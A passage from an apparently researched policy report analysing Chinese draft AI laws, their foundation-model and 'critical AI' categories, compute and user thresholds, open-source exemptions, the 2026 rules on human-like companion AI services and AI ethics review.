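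Officials might read the term more narrowly. Article 43 requires the risk, model and data management systems to follow "national regulations", which could later set a size threshold. The requirements for an outside body and a yearly report do not refer to national regulations.

In *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (2024), a law journal article on how companies that run foundation models should manage safety, Zhou Hui explains why he wants these developers to have special duties. He describes a foundation model as one that developers train in advance on a large amount of raw data and that others can adapt to many tasks. His description contains no number, though he quotes in a footnote the definition in President Biden's executive order, which required at least tens of billions of parameters.

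His main concern is that every product built on a foundation model inherits that model's flaws. On that view, a small model used in thousands of products can matter more than a very large one that nobody uses, which would be a good reason to omit a size threshold. It would also be a reason to count the products, which the Model AI Law does not do. Without any threshold, the law could cover many developers. Zhou Hui cites a count of more than 330 known foundation models worldwide by April 2024.

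He also writes that independent experts and oversight boards may lack the power and resources to affect a company's decisions. Article 43 of his group's own draft has this weakness because it creates a supervisory body without giving it the right to see training records or delay a release.

Zhou Hui does not expect companies to make up for this on their own. They act readily against illegal content and privacy leaks, which threaten their business, but have less reason to look for subtle bias. He therefore proposes turning ethical principles into legal duties, publishing the results of third-party audits, and giving tax relief for safety spending that meets national standards.

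### Compute as something the state supplies

Version 1.0 mentions computing power in its articles on promoting AI. Article 10 supports the open sharing of public computing power. Article 16 commits the state to a national system of data centres, public computing platforms and a market for computing resources, and encourages universities and companies to build their own facilities. It also calls for the "scientific allocation" of compute, which means directing a scarce resource to where it is useful. No duty to report, file or obtain a permit depends on how much computing power a developer uses.

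The drafters took the same view of version 2.0. In the University of Cologne's *Q&A with the creators of China's expert draft AI law* (2024), they say that AI's growing demand for computing power raises concerns about the fair allocation of resources. Their concern is that some developers will get too little.

Zhou Hui's article adds safety testing to the uses for which developers need more compute. He argues that thorough testing, including simulated attacks, takes so much of it that small companies may be unable to pay. This probably overstates the cost of simple tests. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce a token, so a million test answers of 1,000 tokens each take

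2 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^20 FLOP,

or about a week's work for one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed. Automated attacks that try many variations, or long tasks for AI agents, can cost far more, and the tests have to be repeated when the model changes. Even so, for a model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the million answers add less than a hundredth of one percent.

### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

Version 2.0 kept the negative list. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that the drafters included government advisers on AI legislation. In the Cologne interview, the drafters describe nearly the same criteria for the list as in version 1.0, but name social stability and environmental protection among the interests to protect. They still wanted extra duties for foundation models, and according to Zhou Hui's article, version 2.0 requires developers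 of these models to commit the necessary resources to safety.

According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, version 2.0 also added an expert committee on AI ethics, duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax incentives for investment in AI safety. Their names also appear among the drafters of version 3.0, so their account is well informed but not independent.

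The larger change concerned open-source AI, which version 1.0 had not treated separately. The drafters list four measures in version 2.0:

- governments and state-owned companies are encouraged to buy open-source AI that meets national standards;
- the State Council may create tax incentives for it;
- the AI regulator must write compliance guidelines for its developers;
- those who release it can escape some liability for damage.

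Under the liability rule, someone who publishes a code module is not liable for damage it causes if they have clearly disclosed what it does and its security risks. Someone who publishes a whole AI system can have their liability reduced or removed if they prove that their governance is strict enough and that they have taken safety measures.

Neither part of the draft's open-source concessions exempts developers from permits or from the foundation model duties. Liability concerns who pays for damage afterwards, so a concession on liability does not remove the need for a permit before development starts. The drafters say they drew to some extent on the EU's treatment of open-source AI. The EU exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, but the drafters mention no comparable limit on their own concessions.

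*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, multilingual edition, June 2025) again organises permits and filing around a negative list. It describes a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI, protection for whistleblowers, third-party evaluation, and more support for small companies and open-source developers. It also proposes that officials regularly assess whether legal rules still suit the technology.

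MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) describes an updated academic proposal that is probably the same draft. The proposal would clarify when developers may use copyrighted works to train open-source foundation models, and it makes recommendations for AI in medicine and finance. These provisions depend on how developers release a model and where people use it.

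None of these accounts of versions 2.0 and 3.0 mentions a definition of a foundation model, a compute threshold or any other criterion of scale. A summary could easily leave out a definition, but a numerical threshold would have been a much bigger change, and the drafters would probably have mentioned it among their innovations.

### Objections to the permit system

Most early criticism concerned the list's missing contents. In DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a collection of short commentaries, Mingli Shi writes that a long, broad or vague list could still hold back technological progress, and that the draft offers no criteria for judging whether it would. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI makes a similar point and adds that the draft does not explain how the list relates to China's ethics reviews of research. Another contributor, Johanna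 Costigan, calls the listed products off-limits, but companies could develop them with a permit.

Article 73 partly addresses this objection. The AI office would have to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect, so companies would not have to guess whether they were covered, as they do under the public-opinion test. But legislators would still vote on the permit system without knowing how many products it covered. The six months' notice also applies only to the original list. The office would have to publish revisions promptly, but the draft does not protect a developer whose product is added during training.

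The drafters defend the list as a way of limiting regulation. Wang Jun, one of them, said that "clear and specified obligations can significantly improve the business environment". Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a law firm's note, explains that version 2.0 separates permits from registration to spare the industry excessive compliance burdens. This is a fair defence of requiring permits for only some products, but a less convincing one of the whole system, because every other provider would still have to register, including many with no such obligation under the CAC's current rules.

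Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, warns in the DigiChina collection that overlapping filings and security assessments would make compliance harder. The drafters answer that existing rules are "patches" for particular problems, while their law is a "tailored suit". Yet no article of version 1.0 repeals the CAC's rules, so a public chatbot might need the old filings as well as the new one. Shi doubts that a new office would end such overlap unless the law gave it explicit powers and limited those of existing regulators. She notes that China's privacy law was also meant to have a coordinating regulator, but several bodies still share the work.

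Qiheng Chen, another contributor to the collection, approved of the special duties for foundation model developers, whom he called gatekeepers. He objected, however, that version 1.0 made no allowance for open-source researchers who could not afford to comply. Version 2.0 partly addressed this objection with tax incentives, guidelines and limits on liability. A small open-source laboratory would benefit from these measures but might still have to pay for an outside supervisory body.

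The drafters also point to the legal remedies in Article 72 of version 2.0. A company can challenge the refusal of a permit through administrative review or in court, and people directly affected by a product can use the same routes to demand stricter supervision. Without published criteria for the list, though, a court would have little basis for judging the AI office's decision. The rival scholars' draft of March 2024 avoids the problem of prior approval because its heavier duties apply to "critical AI" without requiring developers to get a permit.

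## The scholars' draft AI law and its category of critical AI

In March 2024 a second group of Chinese experts published a complete draft of an AI law. The draft reserves the heavier duties for "critical AI" (关键人工智能), a category that includes foundation models above a certain level of compute, parameters and use, but it does not specify that level. It does not include a negative list of products that need a permit, which the CASS group had proposed.

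The draft by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, has 96 articles. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, who also worked on the safety requirements for generative AI, is the first of its seven listed drafters. Yang Jianjun, Zhao Jingwu, Han Xuzhi, Zheng Zhifeng and Xu Xiaoben teach at five other universities. Cheng Ying is an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute attached to the industry ministry.

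Article 96 leaves the law's effective date blank, and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) lists the text as proposed but not enacted. Most of the drafters explained their choices two months later in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of short essays in a Beihang University journal on why China needs an AI law and what it should contain.

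### Four kinds of critical AI

Article 50 lists four kinds:

- AI applied to critical information infrastructure, meaning networks and systems on which sectors such as energy, transport and finance depend;
- AI that has a significant impact on people's life, freedom, dignity or other personal rights;
- foundation models whose compute, parameters and scale of use reach "a certain level";
- other cases specified in laws and administrative regulations.

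Size matters only for the third kind of critical AI. A small model that detects faults in a power grid would be critical because of where it runs, and a small diagnostic model would be critical because a wrong answer could harm a patient.

The scope of the first two kinds is unclear. The first might include a bank's customer-service chatbot, as AI "applied to" financial infrastructure, even if the bank could switch it off without harm. The second covers what Chinese lawyers call personal rights and interests (人身权益), as distinct from property. Software that refuses someone a loan mainly affects their finances, so it might fall outside this kind, although Colorado's law and the EU's rules on high-risk AI both cover lending.

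The fourth kind lets the State Council add to the list by administrative regulation. A ministry could not do so through its own measures.

### Three measures and one level

To tell whether its foundation model was critical, a developer would need to know how the three measures combine. Suppose officials set the thresholds at 10^25 FLOP, 100 billion active parameters and 10 million users. These figures and the three models below are invented.

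| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Users | If a model must reach all three figures | If one figure is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone maker's chatbot | 9 × 10^22 | 3 billion | 50 million | Not critical | Critical |
| Model sold to a few companies | 1.2 × 10^26 | 400 billion | 5,000 | Not critical | Critical |
| Leading public chatbot | 6 × 10^25 | 200 billion | 50 million | Critical | Critical |

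If a model must reach all three figures, the model with the most compute would not count as critical, because it has few users. Officials also could not identify any model as critical before its launch, because it would have no users yet. If one figure is enough, officials could act on compute alone before a model's release, but the phone maker would have the same duties as the leading laboratories just because many people own its phones.

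The English translation joins the measures with "and" and gives them a single level, which is evidence against treating any one of them as enough. The drafters' comments in Chinese suggest an overall judgement. Zhang Linghan paraphrases the third kind of critical AI as foundation models that reach "a certain capability level" (一定能力级别), and Cheng Ying writes that the law should weigh use, technical capability and number of users together (综合考虑). The draft therefore most likely means that officials would grade each model as a whole, using the three measures as evidence. That would resemble the European Commission's assessment under Annex XIII of the AI Act, but without the presumption at 10^25 FLOP that lets European developers predict the result.

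Zhang's paraphrase does not quite match the article, because wider use does not make a model more capable. Compute and parameters roughly indicate what a model can do, while scale of use indicates how far its mistakes can spread. Article 50 mixes the two without the rule it needs for models that rank high on one and low on the other.

Compute already depends on the parameter count, so counting parameters as well adds little. The two measures would give different results mainly for a large model trained on little data, or for a mixture-of-experts model if officials counted all of its parameters and not only the active ones.

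"Compute" is also open to interpretation. In Articles 10, 12, 15 and 16 the word refers to data centres and their capacity, which the state is to build, share and allocate. The most natural meaning for a foundation model is the computation used to train it, partly because Cheng's essay refers to the European and American rules for large models. Article 94 defines five terms, but not compute or foundation model.

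### Who would set the level

Under Article 58, a national coordinating mechanism would work with the oversight departments to draw up rules on grading and on the security of critical AI. Article 61 directs these departments to write the grading standards and adjust them as technology and uses change. Article 62 makes "the State" responsible for identifying critical AI and announcing the results.

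None of the three names a lead regulator. "Main oversight departments" refers collectively to the State Council's departments and their local counterparts, each responsible for its own field. The health authorities could deal with a diagnostic tool, but a general-purpose model belongs to no single field. Cheng Ying points out that the British government faced the same problem, and she wants China's law to leave room for a coordinating body. The CAC would be an obvious candidate because it already handles the filing of generative AI services.

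Article 61 grades AI by its importance to economic and social development and by the harm it may cause to national security, the public interest or people's rights. The CASS group uses nearly the same words for its negative list, but requires the harm to result from attack, tampering, or illegal access or use. Article 61 has no such condition, so it also covers harm from a system that works as intended, such as a hiring tool that discriminates.

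Article 50 does not require a law or State Council regulation to set the level for foundation models, so the departments could probably set it in a standard and later change it without going back to the legislature. China has left a legal threshold to regulators before. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires companies that handle data on more than a certain number of people to appoint a data protection officer, and leaves the number to the CAC. The CAC set it at one million people in audit measures that took effect in May 2025, more than three years later.

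### Identification, notice and registration

A provider notified that its AI is critical has seven working days to register on a national AI supervision platform and complete the filing. The department then has 30 working days to record the filing or ask for more material, so the procedure takes about seven and a half weeks if the documents are complete. Article 53 does not require the provider to suspend its service in the meantime. Only providers must register, so a developer that leaves others to offer its model to users would not appear on the platform under its own name.

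Wang and colleagues describe this as notification in place of prior approval, with compliance duties starting only after officials have designated the AI as critical. The draft's text supports this reading for registration but is less clear about the other duties, which it applies to "developers and providers of critical AI" without mentioning a notice. A hospital software company could tell from Article 50 alone that its product is critical AI. If it waited for official notice and a patient was harmed, a court would have to decide whether its duties had already begun. A foundation model developer could more easily defend waiting, because it cannot know whether it has reached an unpublished threshold.

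Officials may have trouble identifying models by their training compute. The draft does not require developers to report training compute or announce large training runs, whereas European providers must do so above their threshold. User numbers are often visible from outside, but to learn a model's training compute, Chinese officials would have to rely on voluntary disclosure or use their Article 65 powers to question companies and copy their records.

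The draft also has no equivalent of the right European providers have to argue that their model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. A company could probably challenge the decision under China's general law on administrative review and litigation, but without a published level it would have trouble showing that officials had made a mistake.

The draft dropped the negative list but still requires some licences. Article 49 requires a licence wherever another law or administrative regulation does, and Article 75 requires licences for testing and operating self-driving vehicles.

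### What a provider of critical AI must do

Every developer and provider the law covers would have some safety duties, so the effect of the category lies in what it adds.

| Matter | All AI under the law | Critical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before launch and after significant changes | Also at least once a year, with a report to the authorities |
| Organisation | No specific structure | A specialised security body and a named person responsible for AI protection |
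| Incidents | Report major ones | Keep an emergency plan, activate it and report every incident |
| Official checks | General inspection powers | Regular assessments, random tests, emergency drills and, when necessary, outside audits |
| Fault in a damages case | The provider is liable if it failed in its legal duties | The provider is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault |

Article 51 requires developers and providers to plan, build and operate the security measures at the same time as the AI itself. This is hard to do when officials may not notify a developer that its AI is critical until after training has ended. A developer already working on a large model would have to guess that it will be classified as critical and prepare accordingly. The same article tells developers, providers and users to give priority to "secure and trustworthy" equipment and information services,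 a phrase that in Chinese procurement tends to favour domestic suppliers. Officials would publish a catalogue of approved products.

Under Article 52, the responsible person supervises both development and protective measures. The company must publish this person's contact details and report their name to the authorities. The draft does not specify whether the person can stop a release or must report directly to the board, so they could have little power despite these responsibilities.

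Under Article 54, the company can do the yearly assessment itself or hire an outside body to do it. The content is presumably the same as in the ordinary assessment in Article 42, which covers bias, effects on the public interest and individual rights, ethics review, and whether the safeguards suit the level of risk. Neither article requires testing whether the model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network. For a model that is critical because of its size, such a test would probably be more useful than another check for bias.

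Under Article 56, when an incident happens, the company must activate its emergency plan at once, gather information about the risk, take remedial measures and report promptly. It may interrupt operation when necessary and must resume promptly once the risk is gone, so the decision to stop is left to the company. Officials could order it to suspend business for a serious breach of the law, but the draft gives them no express power to take a dangerous model offline when its provider has broken no rule.

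Article 55 also requires telling users about security risks and giving them a workable way to supervise the system. Under Article 57, a company that merges, splits or dissolves must report this and deal with its critical AI as the authorities require. If an AI laboratory is failing, this rule could determine who ends up with the files of a powerful model.

The fines are the same for critical and ordinary AI. The maximum fine for a serious breach is 50 million yuan (about 7 million US dollars) or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and the managers directly responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan each. Because Article 82 allows a fixed sum instead of a percentage, officials could fine a laboratory that had no turnover the year before. The corresponding article of the CASS group's version 1.0 does not allow this.

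### The burden of proof

Article 85 probably matters more to companies than the registration does. Suppose a diagnostic app misses a tumour and the patient sues. If the app is ordinary AI, the patient must prove the damage, the link between the app and the damage, and the provider's failure to meet a duty under the law, such as assessing the app's risks before launch. Most of the evidence of that failure is in the provider's own files.

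If the app is critical AI, the patient still has to prove the damage and that the app caused it, but the provider must then prove that it was not at fault. It would need its risk assessments, test records and incident reports to do so, so the paperwork required by Articles 51 to 56 would also serve as evidence in its defence. Chinese law already shifts the burden of proof in this way for harm caused by the handling of personal data.

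Wang and colleagues write that the presumption falls on developers, but Article 85 mentions only the provider. Under a separate clause that also covers developers, compensation limits in other laws do not apply if the developer or provider of the critical AI acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

The shift does less for people harmed by products that other companies build on a foundation model. Under Article 90, the company that built the product bears liability. The provider of the foundation model shares it only if it knew or should have known of illegal activity and did not act, and the draft exempts open-source models even from that. For example, a travel agency's booking assistant might give false safety information because of a flaw in the critical model it is built on. The assistant itself would probably be ordinary AI, so the customer would have to prove the agency's failure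 in the usual way. Yet such inherited flaws are a main reason for treating large foundation models separately.

### Borrowing from critical information infrastructure

The drafters modelled the category closely on the State Council's regulations on protecting critical information infrastructure, which took effect in September 2021. Under both, officials identify what is covered and give notice, and the duties match almost item by item. Under the regulations, operators must plan, build and use security measures together with the infrastructure, set up a specialised security body, assess the risks at least once a year, prefer secure and trustworthy products, and report mergers and dissolutions.

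| Matter | Critical information infrastructure | Critical AI in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who identifies it | The regulator of each sector, under its own written rules | "The State", through departments that the draft does not name |
| Main factors | Importance to the sector's core business, harm if the system fails or leaks data, effects on other sectors | Use in infrastructure, impact on personal rights, or level of compute, parameters and use |
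| Who learns the result | The operator and the Ministry of Public Security | The provider, and apparently the public |
| After a major change | The operator reports it and the regulator decides again within three months | No procedure |
| Key staff | Background checks | No background checks |

Under the public-opinion test in the CAC's rules, each company must judge for itself whether it has to file. Notice has a clear advantage over this test because a company that receives a letter knows it must register, and one that doesn't can probably assume it need not.

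The method suits infrastructure better than AI models, though. A regulator knows the power stations or payment systems in its sector, which are few and stay in place for decades. A leading AI company may replace its main model several times a year, and the draft does not specify whether a new version inherits the old one's status. If each version had to be identified afresh, a model could be out of date by the time its provider finished registering it. The infrastructure rules require operators to report changes, and the drafters could have borrowed that requirement too.

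### General-purpose AI in Article 77

Article 77 regulates large models separately, through duties on developers of what the translation calls "AGI". They must use value alignment (training a system to act in line with human intentions and values) and other technical means to keep AGI safe and trustworthy. They must also conduct regular safety assessments "based on risks and system capabilities", report the results to the authorities, and make the system more transparent and explainable.

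The abbreviation "AGI" in the English translation of Article 77 usually stands for artificial general intelligence, which makes the article sound more futuristic than it is. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. Article 94 defines it as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in multiple fields, which would include a chatbot that translates, writes software and answers medical questions. The translator chose "general AI" for the definition for this reason, but the older abbreviation remains in Article 77.

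If the broad meaning is right, Article 77 covers many models that Article 50 does not, because it requires no compute figure, user count or official notice. The developer of a modest general chatbot would have to assess it regularly and report the results, which is close to the yearly assessment for critical AI. The unspecified level in Article 50 would then determine who must register and have a security body and an emergency plan, and who must prove they were not at fault.

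Capability also guides how a developer assesses a model that the law already covers, whereas a threshold would determine whether the law covers it. A more capable model should therefore get a more thorough examination. This is sensible in principle, but Article 77 names no capabilities, tests or intervals, so a developer could meet its wording with a short general report. National standards could specify these details, since Article 64 provides for a state testing platform with a common set of assessments.

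The article is in the chapter on special applications. Zheng Zhifeng counts nine such applications, including general AI, courts, news, medicine and self-driving cars. General AI is the only one of the nine defined by a property of the system rather than by a use or setting. Its placement suggests that the drafters were still thinking mainly in terms of use when they wrote their one article on the safety of very capable models.

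### Would a large open model escape?

Article 95 exempts personal or family use of AI, AI research, and "free and open-source AI" from the entire law. It leaves military AI to the Central Military Commission. On a literal reading, a free and open-source foundation model could not be critical AI, whatever its compute, and Article 77 would not apply to it either.

The details matter a great deal for a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3. *仅靠模型突破成就不了AI大产业* (朱国伟 and 姜宝正, 2026), an article in the trade newspaper China Electronics News, describes it as a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 would presumably exceed any parameter threshold officials were likely to set, at least if they counted the total. Moonshot publishes the model's files but also sells subscriptions to a service that runs on it. In July 2026, two days of unexpectedly heavy demand nearly used up the company's computing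 capacity, and it stopped selling new subscriptions to consumers.

The draft does not define "free" or "open-source", so it could apply to K3 in at least three ways. K3 might be exempt because anyone can download it without paying. It might be covered because Moonshot charges for the service, or because publishing a model's files without its training data does not make it open-source. The law might also treat the download and the paid service separately.

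Han Xuzhi, one of the drafters, supports separate treatment. He says the exception covers the act of providing AI free and open-source, not a type of model. Moonshot would then have duties for its paid service but not for the free files. A cloud company that charged customers to use K3 would also be a provider. If officials identified K3 as critical, the company would need an emergency plan and yearly assessments for a model it had not trained.

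Article 90 also suggests that the drafters may not have meant Article 95 to be as sweeping as it sounds. If Article 95 already took open-source foundation models out of the law, Article 90's exemption for them would matter only for open-source models that were not free, or for services built on open ones.

Han defends the exception on the grounds that people who publish a model cannot effectively control what others do with it, and that additional duties would damage an important part of the industry. The first is a good reason not to hold a publisher responsible for every later use, but a weaker one for excusing it from testing the model before release. Testing is entirely within the publisher's control, and nobody can make up for a lack of it once copies have spread.

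On Han's reading, a laboratory that only published models and sold no service would have no duty to test for dangerous capabilities. The exception is also more of a problem now than when he wrote, because Chinese developers have since published many very large models, and it would exempt much of what a size criterion was presumably meant to cover. The EU's exemption for open-source models excludes those with systemic risk, and the Chinese drafters could have similarly excluded critical AI from their exception.

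The research exception is easier to defend but also leaves out large models. Han wants it because university laboratories would otherwise have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality duties for ordinary experiments. He distinguishes research from development, which aims at a product. If a product reaches other people, the law covers its development too.

Under that test, a company training a future chatbot would have duties from the start, which the Generative AI Measures do not impose, but a laboratory that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP only for its own studies would have none. Han criticises the EU for regulating AI only once it enters the market or comes into use, but his exception brings Chinese law back close to that boundary. The exception also depends on the laboratory's intentions, which can change after training, when it is too late to plan safeguards alongside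 the model.

### Why the drafters left the number open

The drafters presented critical AI mainly as a way of regulating less. Zhang Linghan describes China as a "leading chaser" in AI and argues that the category frees ordinary developers from most of the burden. Cheng Ying says that uniform rules could slow China's effort to catch up. She cites the EU, which concentrates its duties on high-risk uses and systemic-risk models, and the American executive order, which she says requires disclosures only for models more powerful than GPT-4. She describes the American rule by capability and does not suggest a numerical threshold for China.

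Leaving the level blank also fits the drafters' view of what a national AI law should look like. Cheng advises legislators to write provisions that are "coarse rather than detailed" (宜粗不宜细), and Zheng expects the law to leave gaps on purpose for later rules to fill. Zhang Linghan (2024), in the law journal article *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?*, calls for a statute of general principles that legislators complete step by step. A FLOP figure would look out of place in such a statute. These are reasons to keep the number out of the law, but they do not explain why the drafters did not suggest a provisional one in their commentary.

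According to Zhou Hui, who contributed to the same set of essays, version 2.0 of the CASS group's Model AI Law requires filing outside the negative list only from providers with "a certain user scale". Version 1.0 required it from every provider. Companies would again have to wait for the figure to know whether the duty applies to them.

The CASS group has revised its draft several times, but Zhang and her co-drafters do not seem to have published a revision of theirs. MLex's April 2025 report of an updated academic proposal probably concerns the Model AI Law. It could also concern a revision of the Zhang draft, which already has articles on training with copyrighted data, medical AI and a safe harbour for service providers. In June 2026 *中国人工智能立法*, an essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, still described the drafting of a national law as future work.

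## Rules on human-like AI services and on ethics review

The scholars' 2024 draft included a foundation model's "scale of use" as a factor but set no number. In April 2026 the CAC put user numbers into a binding rule, though only for services that imitate a person and form an emotional bond with the user. Research ethics rules issued a few weeks earlier contain no user numbers, but they can apply to an AI project before its result is available to the public.

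### Companion services

The CAC and four other central bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services (人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法) on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). They cover services, such as virtual partners, that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to give the public in China continuing emotional interaction. The measures do not cover customer service, question answering, work assistants, education or research unless they involve such interaction.

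The CAC softened some parts of the December 2025 draft and tightened others, but kept the user figures.

| Matter | December 2025 draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any emotional interaction with a simulated personality | Only continuing emotional interaction, with a list of exclusions |
| User figures for a security assessment | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active | Same |
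| User threatens suicide | A member of staff takes over the conversation and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider must intervene and make the contact, but staff need not take over |
| Companions for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives for anyone under 18; other human-like services need consent for children under 14 |
| Imitating an elderly user's relatives | Banned | No specific ban |
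| Penalties where no other law sets one | Warnings and suspension | Also fines of 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

Lawyers disagree about whether the rules cover foreign services. Han Kun thought the draft's wording could cover a company that serves Chinese users from abroad. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) considers this unlikely under the final text, because that text has no clause on foreign providers like the one in the Generative AI Measures.

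### The user thresholds

Article 22 of the final measures, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated into Japanese, requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial CAC office when:

- it launches a human-like service or adds human-like functions to another service;
- new technology causes a major change in the service;
- the service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
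- there are security risks that may affect national security or the public interest;
- the CAC or another department has specified some other circumstance.

The CAC or one of its provincial offices can also order an assessment.

The third trigger is a number that a company can compare with its own records, which the CAC's AI rules of 2022 and 2023 did not offer, even though the 2022 rules listed the scale of users as a grading factor. It counts the people a service reaches and has almost nothing to do with the amount of computation. Suppose that a companion app runs on a model with 3 billion parameters, and that 100,000 users each exchange 10,000 tokens a day with it. At two operations per parameter for each token, the app needs

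(2 × 3 × 10^9) × (10^5 × 10^4) = 6 × 10^18 FLOP a day.

One Nvidia A100 running at full speed would finish this in under five and a half hours. The provider would need more chips to handle busy evenings, but the service could cross the user threshold with very little hardware.

The threshold of 100,000 people is low, at about one in 14,000 of China's population. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population. The EU also uses an even lower figure of 10,000 business users, but only as one factor in designating a systemic-risk model.

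Chinese regulators had used the figure of 1 million before. Since February 2022, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, online platforms holding the personal information of more than 1 million users have had to apply for a cybersecurity review before listing their shares abroad. The CAC may have borrowed the figure, although the risk is different, because a data leak affects everyone whose data the company holds, while emotional dependence affects some users badly and most not at all.

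A provider must do an assessment at launch, even if its app has only 500 users, and another when the service grows to the threshold. The second assessment makes sense because the provider must examine how long people use the service, their ages, how the service handles users in crisis and what users complain about. The provider can only guess at most of this before launch.

### How a provider would know

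Han Kun said that the launch and user-number triggers were fairly easy to apply, while "major change" and possible effects on national security left room for interpretation. Registered users are the simpler of the two counts because providers must have users register and give their age. The total rarely falls, since people who stop using an app often leave their accounts open, so an app with a million old accounts and 20,000 current users would still meet the threshold.

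Monthly active users are harder to count, and the measures do not define them. A provider has to decide whether a person counts after opening the app or only after sending a message, and whether to use the latest month, the highest month or an average. It also has to decide whether a person with two accounts counts twice.

The largest uncertainty is which users count when a general chatbot has a companion feature. Suppose a chatbot has 2 million monthly users and 3% of them (60,000) talk to its virtual characters. The provider is below the threshold if only those 60,000 count, but at 20 times the threshold if all its users do. Article 22 refers to registered and monthly active users without qualification, so a cautious provider would count everyone.

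The monthly user threshold can miss a company that supplies models to other firms. If 20 companion apps with 80,000 monthly users each rely on the same model, the model reaches up to 1.6 million people, but no app crosses the threshold. The draft measures defined a provider as an organisation or individual that uses AI to offer human-like services, but the final text drops the definition. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董慧娟 and 汪彬, 2026), a journal article on the measures, criticises the unclear position of the regulated companies and calls for separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

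The measures also set no deadline for the assessment after a service crosses the threshold. The draft required providers to assess "in accordance with relevant state provisions", which probably meant the 2018 rules, with their limit of 30 working days for services already online. The final text omits the phrase, but the 2018 rules may well apply anyway, since many companion apps would meet the public-opinion test.

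After the draft came out, SESEC expected national standards to add further detail, including quantified thresholds. A standard could define "active user" without any change to the measures.

### What the provider must do

Crossing the threshold leads to an assessment and a report, but the provider's everyday duties do not depend on its size. It must tell users that they are talking to AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, let them leave without trying to keep them talking, and provide a special mode for minors. It may not aim to replace users' social lives or make them dependent. It also needs separate consent to train a model on sensitive personal information from their conversations, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise.

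The provincial CAC office reviews the reports on paper every year and checks the facts. If a provider has not done a required assessment, the office must set a deadline for it and may inspect the company. App stores must check that a human-like service has completed its assessment and filing before they list it. Fines reach 200,000 yuan (a little under US$30,000) only when a violation has harmed someone's life or health.

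Article 26 also requires providers to file their algorithms under the 2022 rules and officials to check the filing materials every year. Latham & Watkins read this as applying to companies that the 2022 rules already require to file.

董慧娟 and 汪彬 also object that the measures identify vulnerable users too simply. The special protections go mainly to minors and the elderly, but a lonely or depressed 35-year-old may be more likely to become dependent. They propose considering users' mental condition and requiring a risk evaluation in advance. The user threshold similarly gives every user the same weight. An app for 5,000 people in psychological distress could do more harm than one that tells jokes to 200,000, yet only the second would need another assessment because of its size, though the CAC could still order one for the first.

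### Ethics review before a project begins

A company developing a companion model may also face an ethics review much earlier. In 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology and other bodies issued trial measures requiring ethics review of research that could affect people, animals, public order or the environment. The industry ministry and nine other agencies added specific rules for AI on 20 March 2026, after consulting on a draft in August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* (2026).

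The AI ethics measures (人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）) cover scientific research and technical development in China that may raise ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They apply to universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies, whether or not these offer a service to the public. A laboratory that keeps a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for its own researchers need not file under the Generative AI Measures, but it could need an ethics review.

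The project leader must decide whether the work "may" raise such risks. The drafters seem to have meant this broadly, because they provide a simplified procedure for projects whose risks are no higher than those of daily life. If those projects need review, it would be hard to argue that training a very capable model does not.

The leader applies to the organisation's own ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if there is no suitable committee. The application must describe:

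- the purpose, plan and funding of the project;
- the algorithms, the sources of data and the methods of testing;
- the expected products, uses and users;
- the ethical risks and the plans for controlling them.

It does not have to state training compute or parameter count. At least five members attend the meeting, with backgrounds in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. They look at the benefit to people, fairness, control of the system, transparency, traceability and privacy. On control, they check whether the model copes with extreme situations, whether users can intervene, and whether there is an emergency plan. The review items do not include testing whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

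The committee normally has 30 calendar days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. It can also suspend or stop a project it has approved. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) describes the review as close to administrative approval before a project starts, and compares the continuing supervision with that of drugs and medical research.

The comparison is a little generous. In the ordinary procedure, the reviewers usually work for or are appointed by the organisation that wants the project to go ahead, although it must take measures to protect their independence. Follow-up reviews can be 12 months apart, so a whole training run could take place between two of them. The project leader must report changes in risk between reviews, but this depends on the leader noticing them.

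### The list of activities that need a second review

Some projects must also go to a group of experts organised by a ministry or the provincial government. The 2023 measures had a list of such activities, which included biomedical work such as altering the genes of human embryos as well as some kinds of AI. The 2026 measures provide for a list limited to AI. Han Kun describes three kinds:

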